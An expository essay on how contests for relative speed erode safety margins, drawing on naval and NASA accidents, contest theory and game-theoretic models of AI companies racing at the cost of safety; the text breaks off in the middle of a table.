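# What happens to safety margins when organisations compete on relative speed

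## Relative goals, safety margins and risk appetite

An organisation has an absolute objective when it succeeds by reaching a fixed standard, whatever anyone else does, as when a highway authority must open a sound bridge. It has a relative objective when it succeeds only by doing better than a rival or arriving earlier, as when a company wants to launch before its competitor. The distinction matters because safety work such as inspections, repeat tests and repairs usually delays delivery, and delay is a greater disadvantage when a rival may get there first. Economists, engineers and historians have studied this problem in navies, space agencies, financial trading and sport, and more recently researchers have studied it in companies that develop artificial intelligence.

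A contest, which economists also call a tournament, is a situation in which reward depends on rank. A race is a contest decided by who is first or furthest along, and the prize is what the winner gets beyond what the loser gets. A safety margin is the time, testing, spare capacity or protective equipment that an organisation keeps beyond what it needs when all goes well. Designers often use up margin as a design matures, according to the *design margin* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A shrinking margin is therefore not by itself a sign of recklessness.

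Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of its goal. It is close to what NASA calls acceptable risk, which is risk that the people responsible understand and agree to take no further action on. The two can differ, because a firm under pressure can drop a test without anyone having agreed to the extra danger.

### Two shipyards

Two hypothetical shipyards are building the same submarine. The navy tells one to deliver a boat that works and the other to deliver before a rival country does. (The Soviet builders of K-19, the missile submarine whose reactor cooling failed in 1961, were in such a race.) An inspector finds a doubtful pipe joint that will take two weeks to repair.

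For the yard with a standard to meet, a two-week delay costs wages and perhaps a late fee, while a boat with a bad joint does not count as delivered. The racing yard has to consider whether the delay will lose it first place. It faces the same question in nearly every decision: how many of the other joints to inspect, whether to repeat a test that gave an odd result, whether to start production before development and testing have finished (a practice called concurrency), and who has the power to halt the work.

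The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, resembles the yard with a standard. Sullivan (2003) described it to a committee of Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Workers must leave signed records of their work on the parts that keep water out or bring the boat back up. Without those records the navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. The programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop certification until a problem is resolved.

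Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat. In the forty years after SUBSAFE began it lost one, the Scorpion, which it had not certified under the programme. The improvement is large, but submarines and crew training also changed over those decades, so it is hard to say how much of it came from SUBSAFE. Standards also need upkeep. Reviewers in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals.

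### When everyone speeds up

Suppose the racing yard and its rival are equally fast, and the winner gets a contract worth $100 million. A yard that skips a set of tests finishes sooner, but has accidents that cost it $20 million on average. If both yards make the same choice, they tie and a coin toss decides who gets the contract. The table shows the racing yard's average payoff in millions of dollars, based on these illustrative figures.

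| | Rival keeps its tests | Rival skips its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yard keeps its tests | 50 | 0 |
| Yard skips its tests | 80 | 30 |

Skipping the tests pays better in both columns. The rival faces the same table, so both yards skip. Neither gains a place, and each can expect $30 million instead of the $50 million it could have expected if both had tested. A yard with an absolute objective, which gets its $100 million for a working boat whenever it arrives, would lose $20 million by skipping the tests.

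The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general form of this trap for any number of people. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players, most of whom then played without helmets. One player had told Newsweek that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet. Many players believed, rightly or wrongly, that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. But the magazine also mentioned vanity and fear of ridicule, so competitive advantage was probably not their only reason.

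A columnist in the Taipei Times (2005) also pointed out that players who go without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose, but these players value their safety more than their choice to play bareheaded suggests. If the same is true of organisations, the risk that one of them takes in a race may be well above the risk it would choose under a common rule, meaning a limit or safety requirement that binds every competitor.

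Economists call what people compete for in such cases a positional good. Fred Hirsch coined the term in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never quite defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Masters, seafront land and leadership jobs. Robert Frank, the economist who has since developed the idea most, uses the term for goods whose value depends on comparison with others of their kind. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of a suit for a job interview. When some candidates buy expensive suits, the others have to match them or accept worse odds. Once everyone has bought one, each candidate has the same chance of the job as before but less money.

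First place in a race is a positional good in both senses, because there is only one first place and it is defined by comparison. Hirsch's sense is more useful for thinking about organisations because it does not assume that anyone is vain. Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply of something desirable is enough to set off wasteful competition, even if nobody cares about status. Two yards competing for one contract can be indifferent to prestige and still end up in the bottom right corner of the table. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), The Harvard Crimson's review of Hirsch's book, compared the effect to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does.

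The analogy is limited because an expensive suit does nothing for the employer, while a submarine or a vaccine that arrives early can be used sooner. When everyone speeds up, the ranks stay the same and the added risk remains, but the customer may benefit from the earlier delivery. Whether that benefit justifies the risk depends on how much safety was given up and how much time was saved.

### How margins wear away

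The yards in the table make one decision, knowing the odds, but real organisations more often lose their margins in small steps that nobody thinks of as decisions about safety. The standard account of how this happens comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial accidents.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm fails economically, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do things. Both movements carry the work towards the safety boundary. People also keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen likened to the jostling of molecules in a gas, so they have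 many chances to discover which shortcuts save money or effort.

Organisations have few chances to discover where the boundary of safe operation is, because hazardous systems have several layers of protection and neglecting one usually has no visible effect. The danger depends on whether people in other departments have been neglecting their layers too. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's stability, its cargo, the number of passengers, the design of the berth and the crew's working patterns all contributed. The people who made them were saving costs in their own areas without seeing how their decisions affected the whole system.

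Safety campaigns counter this pressure, but Rasmussen argued that they work only while someone sustains them. Adding margin may not help much either, since people adapt to it and use it up. He thought it more promising to make the safety boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there.

The model is a diagram without equations, and Rasmussen supported it largely with field studies and accident reports. He did not compare the firms that had accidents with firms that were under the same pressure and had none. The model is also vague about the role of competition. Rasmussen attributed the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl to a drift under cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment", but Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no commercial rival. Pressure from a budget or a deadline seems to be enough to cause the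 drift.

### Deadlines without rivals

In 2002 NASA was working to a deadline, though it had no rival to beat. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress, the agency had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a section called Node 2. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), meeting that date came to require ten space shuttle flights in less than sixteen months. As delays used up the slack in the schedule, managers reduced some of the testing, ran more tasks in parallel and planned a third shift of workers. Headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

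In October 2002 a large piece of insulating foam came off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch. Managers had treated every earlier known loss from that spot as an anomaly, which engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers asked for a study and kept flying. Foam from the same spot struck Columbia in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return with seven people aboard.

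Senior managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. The workforce disagreed, and the Board concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the workforce. However, the date was only one of several causes. Debris had damaged the shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had grown used to it long before it planned Node 2.

The loss of the American submarine Thresher in 1963, which killed all 129 people aboard and led the navy to create SUBSAFE, is a similar case. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. Sullivan told Congress that during its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the work must not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those joints were sub-standard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400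 bad joints. Nobody knows exactly why it sank, but the navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

The head of the court of inquiry told Congress that the builders of Thresher's nuclear plant worked to very exacting tolerances, while workers elsewhere on the boat treated their design criteria as goals and took liberties to finish on time (*What Sank The Thresher?*, Invention & Technology). The written specifications for the two areas were fairly similar. The pressure to finish therefore seems to have reduced safety margins only where people thought the standard was negotiable.

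Deadline pressure and rivalry can both lead a shipyard to skip an inspection, but they respond to different remedies. If the pressure comes from a deadline, whoever set it can allow three more months, which the yard can spend on testing. Giving two racing yards three more months each leaves the pressure in place, because each still gains by finishing before the other. In practice the two causes are hard to tell apart, since managers who fear a rival tend to respond by setting deadlines, and the workers see only the deadlines. Blaming competition for a thin safety margin requires some reason to think the margin would have been thicker if the rival had been slower or absent.

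### Four conditions

How far a rival erodes safety depends on the circumstances, and four of them matter in almost every setting that researchers have studied.

The most obvious factor is the size of the prize. In the table, skipping the tests raises a yard's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the rival does. On a $100 million contract, that advantage is worth $50 million, more than the $20 million the yard expects to lose in accidents. On a $30 million contract, it is worth only $15 million, so both yards keep their tests even though they are still racing.

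Who bears the cost of failure also matters. Suppose the accidents cost $70 million, of which the yard pays $20 million and the crews and the public bear the rest. The yard still skips the tests, because it counts only its own share. It would run them if it had to pay the full $70 million. The danger that one competitor's speed creates for others is called a hazard externality. Frank gives the example of heavy cars. The odds of dying in a collision rise roughly fivefold when the other vehicle is one of the largest on the road, but the driver of the large vehicle has no reason to count that danger when buying it.

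Safety margins can also depend on whether rivals can see each other's progress. Schelling noted that people can easily count snow tyres but not the tow chains in other cars' boots, and that they often have to make once-for-all choices without knowing what others are doing. This makes no difference in the two-yard table, where skipping tests is the better choice whatever the rival does. It matters when the best choice depends on how close the rival is, because a yard that has to guess may cut its tests to beat a competitor who is years behind. It also matters for enforcement, since competitors who cannot check on one another have little reason to trust a common rule.

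The last condition is whether the organisation is ahead or behind, and by how much. An organisation with a long enough lead can keep all its tests and still win. One that is far enough behind gains nothing by skipping a few tests, though it may be tempted to take a big risk for a small chance of winning, which is a standard result in contest theory. On this simple reasoning, the pressure to cut safety margins is strongest when the two competitors are close together.

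### What the evidence can show

A mathematical model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and which assumption is responsible for it, but not that any real yard behaves that way. Experimenters can randomly assign some people to be paid for reaching a standard and others for beating an opponent, and so attribute a difference in risk-taking to the form of the reward. However, their subjects usually play for small sums, and no lives are at risk.

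Field data come from people with careers and fortunes at stake, but their rivals are not randomly assigned. If firms that are behind take more risks, their recklessness may be why they fell behind. Case histories can trace how a schedule led to a decision to skip an inspection, as the Columbia investigators did. But investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and they seldom cover organisations that skipped the same inspection and had no accident, so case histories alone cannot show how often a thin margin ends in disaster.

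## Why rewards for rank make losing gambles attractive in theory

The racing shipyard skipped its tests to save time. Economists have found that rewarding rank can also make people prefer a plan that saves no time, delivers less on average and is riskier.

Suppose two firms compete for a customer. Each can follow a safe plan that yields 10 units of output, or take a gamble that yields 11 units with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble yields 8.8 units on average, so a firm paid by the unit has no reason to take it unless it enjoys risk. Suppose instead that the customer gives a single prize to whichever firm produces more, and tosses a coin if they tie. The table shows a firm's chance of winning.

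| | Rival plays safe | Rival gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | 50% | 20% |
| Firm gambles | 80% | 50% |

Gambling raises a firm's chance of winning the prize by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, so both firms gamble. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the customer gets an average of 8.8 units from each firm instead of 10.

The prize depends on who is ahead, not on the size of the lead. A firm that loses by eleven units is no worse off than one that loses by one, so it makes sense to accept an occasional collapse in return for a frequent small lead. A different gamble with the same average might not be attractive. A coin toss between 11 and 6.6 units also averages 8.8, but it beats the safe plan only half the time, so a firm whose rival follows the safe plan gains nothing from it. Many safety shortcuts resemble the first gamble, with a frequent small saving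 and a rare disaster.

A fixed standard can have the same effect if it is slightly above what the safe plan can produce. A firm without a rival would play safe if the customer demanded 10 units, but it would gamble if the customer demanded 11 and paid nothing for less, because the safe plan would then earn nothing. In a contest, the rival's output takes the place of the standard, and each firm has to worry that the rival will produce slightly more than the safe plan can.

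### What failure has to cost

Now suppose a firm whose gamble fails must pay damages as well as losing its chance of the prize. Gambling raises its chance of winning by 0.3 and carries a 0.2 chance of failure, so it is worthwhile on average as long as 0.3 times the prize exceeds 0.2 times the damages. The firm therefore plays safe only if the damages would exceed 1.5 times the prize, or $150 million for a prize of $100 million. This threshold is the same whether or not the rival gambles.

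The threshold is much higher when failure is rare. If a gamble succeeds with probability p and success always beats the safe plan, failure has to cost the firm more than (p − ½)/(1 − p) prizes to deter it from gambling. For example, a shortcut might yield 10.05 units instead of 10, but yield nothing one time in a hundred. It produces less than the safe plan on average, but it beats a safe rival 99 per cent of the time, so failure would have to cost the firm more than 49 prizes to deter it. Few firms own enough to lose that much. If outsiders bear half of the damage, the total damage has to exceed 98 prizes.

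### Effort and luck

The economists who first modelled tournaments thought well of them. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, wanted to know why companies pay people by rank when they could pay them for what they produce. In their model a worker's output is the sum of skill, which is costly to acquire, and luck. Two workers compete, and the employer pays W₁ to the one who produces more and W₂ to the other. Each worker acquires skill until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to the expected prize:

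marginal cost of skill = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The term g(0) measures how likely luck is to leave the two workers so close that a little extra skill decides the result. A wider gap between the prizes makes people work harder, while raising both prizes equally affects only whether they enter. Employers who compete for workers choose the gap at which the cost of an extra unit of skill equals its value. Workers then choose the same level of skill as they would if the employer paid them for each unit of output.

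Lazear and Rosen used this result to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. The president's salary is a prize that motivates everybody below, so it can triple even though the person's skills have not. They also found that an absolute objective, such as a bonus for beating a fixed standard, can produce the same effort as a relative one, such as a bonus for beating a colleague.

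However, Lazear and Rosen mention in a footnote that their workers cannot choose how variable their output is. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets them choose it and finds that they take too much risk and make little effort. As Jacober and Santos-Pinto explain in *Less Risk, More Effort*, a little extra skill is less likely to decide the contest when luck varies more, so both workers make less effort. If luck follows a bell curve, doubling its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) halves g(0), and with it the reward for extra skill. Two equally able workers each win half the time however much luck varies, so taking more risk saves them effort without changing their odds.

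Hvide proposed giving the highest prize to the worker with the most moderate output, which can restore high effort and low risk. This scheme might suit a bank better than a laboratory, where the employer may want an extraordinary result.

### Deciding when to stop

In Hvide's model, average output falls because people work less, and the risk itself doesn't lower it. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, studied gambles that lose money on average. They began with online casino tournaments, in which every player pays an entry fee and gambles with a stack of chips, and whoever has the most chips at the end wins the prize. They suggested that fund managers competing for a bonus, or firms trying to outlast each other in a declining industry, might be in a similar position.

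In the two-player version, each player starts with a project worth, say, 100. Its value moves up and down at random but falls on average, a process called Brownian motion with downward drift. A player can stop at any time and keep the project's current value, but has to stop if it falls to zero. Neither can see how the other is doing, and whoever stops at the higher value wins. If the players were instead paid a share of the final value, they would do best to stop at once, since waiting loses money on average.

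In the contest, it is not an equilibrium for both players to stop immediately, because either could do better by changing strategy alone. If both stop at 100, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. But if one player is going to stop at 100, the other can carry on until their own project reaches either 101 or zero. Without drift, it reaches 101 first about 99 times in 100, and a slight downward drift hardly changes that. Nor can both players settle on a higher value, because each could then aim slightly above it.

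The players therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium a player must have the same chance of winning by stopping as by carrying on, at every value that the project might reach before the top of the range. Otherwise the player would always prefer one or the other and become predictable. From this condition Seel and Strack derived the probability F(x) that a player finishes with x or less:

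F(x) = ½ × (e^(kx) − 1) / (e^(100k) − 1), where k = −2μ/σ²

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when the project tends to lose value, and σ is the size of the random movements. The formula applies up to the value at which F reaches 1. As the drift approaches zero, the formula simplifies to x/200, so a player is equally likely to finish anywhere between 0 and 200. A player can achieve this by drawing a random number between 0 and 100 and stopping once the project has gained or lost that much.

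Without drift, the contest makes the players' results far more variable, but they still finish with 100 on average. With a downward drift, each player still has an even chance of finishing above 100, but the gains are smaller than the losses. The table, calculated from the formula, shows how much a player loses on average depending on how bad the gamble is, measured by the chance that a project left running would double in value before falling to zero.

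| Chance of doubling before reaching zero | Average loss in the contest |
|---|---|
| 50% (no drift) | 0% |
| 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 27% | 7.7% |
| 14% | 8.6% |
| 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.005% | 3.1% |

The loss is greatest, at about 8.6 per cent of the starting value, when the gamble is only moderately bad. A worse gamble loses more per hour, but players stop sooner because it gives them less chance of getting ahead. If something similar happens with safety, the shortcuts that do the most damage may be the mildly harmful ones, because people soon give up the plainly terrible ones.

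This behaviour depends on being able to stop when ahead. Seel and Strack point out that if players had to choose a stopping date in advance, they would stop immediately whenever the drift was negative, because at any later date they would more likely than not be below 100. If they can decide as they go, the same losing gamble can offer a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss.

*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024), which tested the model in a laboratory, adds that neither the size of the prize nor the players' attitude to risk affects the theoretical result. When the only possible outcomes are winning and losing, even a risk-averse player does best by maximising the chance of winning. This no longer holds when failure brings a penalty beyond losing the contest, as the 1.5-prize threshold shows.

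### Leaders and laggards

Competitors seldom start level, and more luck helps the laggard by bringing the contest closer to a coin toss. Suppose the difference in luck between the two sides follows a bell curve, and the leader's advantage equals one standard deviation of that difference. The leader then wins 84 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation doubles, this falls to 69 per cent. A laggard therefore has reason to seek risk, and a leader has reason to avoid it. Jacober and Santos-Pinto credit this conclusion to Bronars (1986), who first analysed tournaments in which the contestants choose their risk.

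In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson found the same pattern in an ongoing contest where the payoff at each moment depends on who is ahead and by how much. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. When the gap is small, both players take risks.

But a leader who cannot see the laggard may have no safe way to protect a lead. In Seel and Strack's contest, if one player starts at 100 and the other at 50, the laggard carries on until the project reaches 100 or zero. If it reaches 100, the laggard then plays like an equal. Without drift, the laggard has an even chance of ruin and a one-in-four chance of winning. With the drift that causes equal players the greatest average loss, the laggard's chance of ruin is about 72 per cent.

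The leader in this model gambles exactly as much as it would against an equal. If it stopped at 100, the laggard could aim for 101 and, without drift, win almost half the time instead of a quarter.

Leaders may also have reason to gamble when both sides face the same risk. Suppose both firms can bet on an untested technology that will either work for both or fail for both. A leader who copies the laggard's bet then stays ahead either way. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments* (2008), Nieken and Sliwka allowed for every degree of correlation between the two gambles and found that risk-taking depended crucially on that correlation and on the size of the lead.

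A laggard needs to do something the leader is not doing. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, the laggard chooses a less promising line of research because its results are less closely tied to the leader's. The leader then moves further ahead on average, but the laggard's choice is still sensible because following the leader along the better path would give it little chance of overtaking.

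All this assumes that competitors know where they stand. Jacober and Santos-Pinto studied contestants who overestimate their own ability. Two evenly matched contestants who overestimate themselves enough will each believe they are the favourite and choose low risk. By the same reasoning, a firm that wrongly believes it is behind could take a gamble it does not need.

### More rivals and other prizes

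When only one competitor can win, adding competitors makes the gambling much more extreme. In the Seel and Strack contest without drift, a player who starts at 100 has a 5 per cent chance of finishing below 10 against one rival and about a 60 per cent chance against nine. Finishing second of ten is worth no more than finishing last, so each player aims for a very high value and usually fails to reach it.

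*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examines how other ways of dividing the prizes affect risk. In the model, contestants can make their results as variable as they like, provided the average stays the same and no result falls below zero. For a given number of contestants, they take the most risk when only the winner gets a prize. They take the least when everyone except the worst performer gets the same reward, because they then have little reason to aim high and a strong reason not to come last.

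However, reducing the gap between first and last can also increase risk-taking. Suppose three firms compete for prizes of 10, 4 and 0, and a government moves 2 from the top prize to the bottom one, making them 8, 4 and 2. First place's advantage over last falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, while second place's falls by 50%, from 4 to 2. By the reasoning in *Winning ways*, the firms will therefore take more risk, because finishing last now costs them less compared with finishing second.

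In *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, Gilpatric (2009) found that an organiser can eliminate wasteful risk-taking by combining a prize for first place with a penalty for last. Using both lets the organiser control effort and risk separately. This works for safety only if the competitor that takes the risk and fails also finishes last. If a shipyard finishes last because it ran all its tests, the penalty gives it a reason to run fewer next time.

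### Variance and speed

Most of these models deal with variance, meaning how widely results are spread, and hardly address speed. In many of them, a contestant who fails loses only the prize. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) is closer to the shipyard's problem. Its contestants choose how fast to work, and those who hurry make more mistakes. On average, the mistakes exactly cancel the gain from working faster, so hurrying changes only how variable the result is. Each contestant also has a preferred pace and incurs a penalty for departing from it.

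In this model, laggards always work faster than their preferred pace. Leaders may speed up or slow down, since a leader who avoids mistakes has a good chance of winning. If departing from the preferred pace lowers a competitor's payoff enough, laggards slow down as the gap widens. When the gap is small, leaders and laggards both work faster, and more competitors make them work faster still.

That is almost the reverse of the Seel and Strack result, in which a laggard takes more risk the further behind it starts. The difference seems to come from what a contestant loses by taking risks. In the model by Gürtler and colleagues, hurrying carries a penalty whether or not it leads to victory, so a contestant with little hope of winning has less reason to hurry. In the Seel and Strack contest, a ruined contestant loses only the prize, which a distant laggard would probably have lost anyway. Knowing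 who bears the losses from failure therefore helps to predict whether the most reckless competitor will be just behind the leader or far behind.

In each of these models, taking more risk lowers average output or leaves it unchanged, but a shipyard that skips its tests usually delivers sooner.

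## Models of races in which safety costs speed

Since 2013 researchers have built models in which competitors can finish a race sooner by giving up some safety. Most of these models concern artificial intelligence. Economists had been modelling patent races since the 1970s, but in those models a losing firm usually lost only the prize and the money it had spent. In the AI models, the winner's haste can also cause a disaster that harms everyone, including competitors who took every precaution.

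The models have hardly any data behind them, and because their assumptions differ, they give opposite answers to some practical questions.

### Safety and the size of a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Choosing full safety rather than none lowers a team's score by one point, so when μ is high, capability affects who wins more than safety choices do.

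A team receives 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can catch up only by going down to s − Δ. It would then expect s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. The leader can afford the safety level at which these are equal:

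s = Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is larger than e

With enmity at its maximum, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead takes no risk.

Now suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

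| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing how the teams compare. A team without this knowledge chooses a safety level to suit an average race, but a team that knows it has a close rival gives up nearly all its safety.

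In some cases, though, adding teams lowers the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Enmity depends partly on how much the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings. Suppose the winner donates half, to causes that the teams value 80 per cent as much as winning the money themselves. This reduces an enmity of 1 to about 0.56, and a leader 0.3 points ahead then raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.54. The teams would have to trust the winner to pay, which may be hard if winning makes it powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

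### Copying the successful

Teams in Armstrong's model choose once and calculate perfectly. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated competitors who race over many rounds and tend to copy whoever is doing better. A safe competitor pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed v, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Whoever finishes first gets the prize, and competitors who tie share it.

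If the prize is much larger than the income along the way, two safe competitors earn half the prize each over the whole race. Two unsafe ones also earn half each, in less time, if they escape the setback. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, so the comparison is between 1 and (1 − p)v. Competitors as a group do better by playing safe when

p > 1 − 1/v

But an unsafe competitor who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe play tends to spread by imitation only if it earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires a higher risk:

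p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes a competitor 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Above 78 per cent, the danger makes safe play spread without regulation. Below 33 per cent, competitors are better off taking the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would then reduce welfare.

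That warning needs careful interpretation, because welfare here means the competitors' average earnings. People outside the race might not think a 30 per cent chance of disaster is worth taking. Counting earnings per round also favours speed, because winning the same prize in two-thirds of the time raises the earnings per round from it by 50 per cent.

The simulations included competitors that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This threat of retaliation has often sustained cooperation in other repeated games, but here it hardly matters when the prize is large and near, because the careful competitor has already fallen behind and lost the prize by the time it responds. Safe play does much better in very long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize. It can spread even where the competitors would earn more by taking risks.

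### Racing for a prize not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm must split its budget between speed and safety. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes each devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

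The model also has a critical number of firms, above which all firms race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to gain.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe, which has a probability of 20 per cent, costs every firm $100 billion. With three firms in the race, each expects to gain about $7 billion. With four, the critical number in this example, each expects to break even, and with ten, each expects to lose $12 billion. But a firm that drops out of the ten-firm race still faces nearly the same danger and has no chance of the prize, so it expects to lose about $20 billion. Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms that would suffer the catastrophe anyway "may as well participate and hope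 to be the one that wins".

The effect of extra resources on risk depends on the same cutoff. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms, the firms put some of them into safety, which lowers the risk. When there are many firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore lower the risk when there are many firms and raise it when there are few.

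### When a rival can respond

A firm in that ten-firm race assumes that the others will carry on without it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for progress in safety research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the leader's distance above the threshold.

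A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A firm that races adds 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time than one that keeps level with the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival will race regardless, a firm gains (1 − g)α by racing too rather than falling behind. These two gains are the cutoffs in the table. The hazard is an average over the course of a race, weighted by its effect on profit.

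| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race, and both prefer this to going slowly |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Can keep pace with safety, and no longer race in all circumstances |

When the hazard is in the middle range, both firms would prefer that they both go slowly, but neither can make that happen alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make it race. When the hazard is high, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If safety has already fallen far behind, however, the leader may keep racing whatever its rival does, because safety would take too long to catch up.

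A more severe danger thus makes restraint easier in this model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. A country that deploys AGI first may win or may cause a global catastrophe. If it waits, its rival deploys and the possible catastrophe is the same, so the catastrophe cancels out and only the prize affects its choice. A worse catastrophe therefore deters nobody and only widens what Tan calls the suicide region, in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

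The two results differ because Tan's players are in the middle of a race and assume the rival will advance regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's pause can lead the other to pause, so pausing reduces the danger. The cancellation also requires catastrophe to be equally likely whoever deploys and whenever they do. If a few more months of testing would lower the risk, or if one side is more careful, the terms no longer cancel.

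### The price of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from the prize and how much from the hazard externality. The model follows three AI companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

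A company that finishes a month earlier gains in two ways. Money now is worth more than money later, which adds 0.25 per cent to the value of what it stands to gain. Its odds of winning the commercial prize also improve, which adds 2.5 per cent. Against this total of 2.75 per cent it has to set the extra danger. But a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, and each company counts only its own, which is a third of the industry's loss. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's hazard by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. With N companies, the general condition is

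hazard saved by a month's delay ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The three terms on the right are discounting (0.25 per cent), the hazard externality (0.5 per cent) and the contest (7.5 per cent). If a common rule slows every company equally, no company gains on another and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so only the discounting term (0.25 per cent) remains.

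The table shows what follows. All the figures are Gan's except the 37 months, which comes from applying the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
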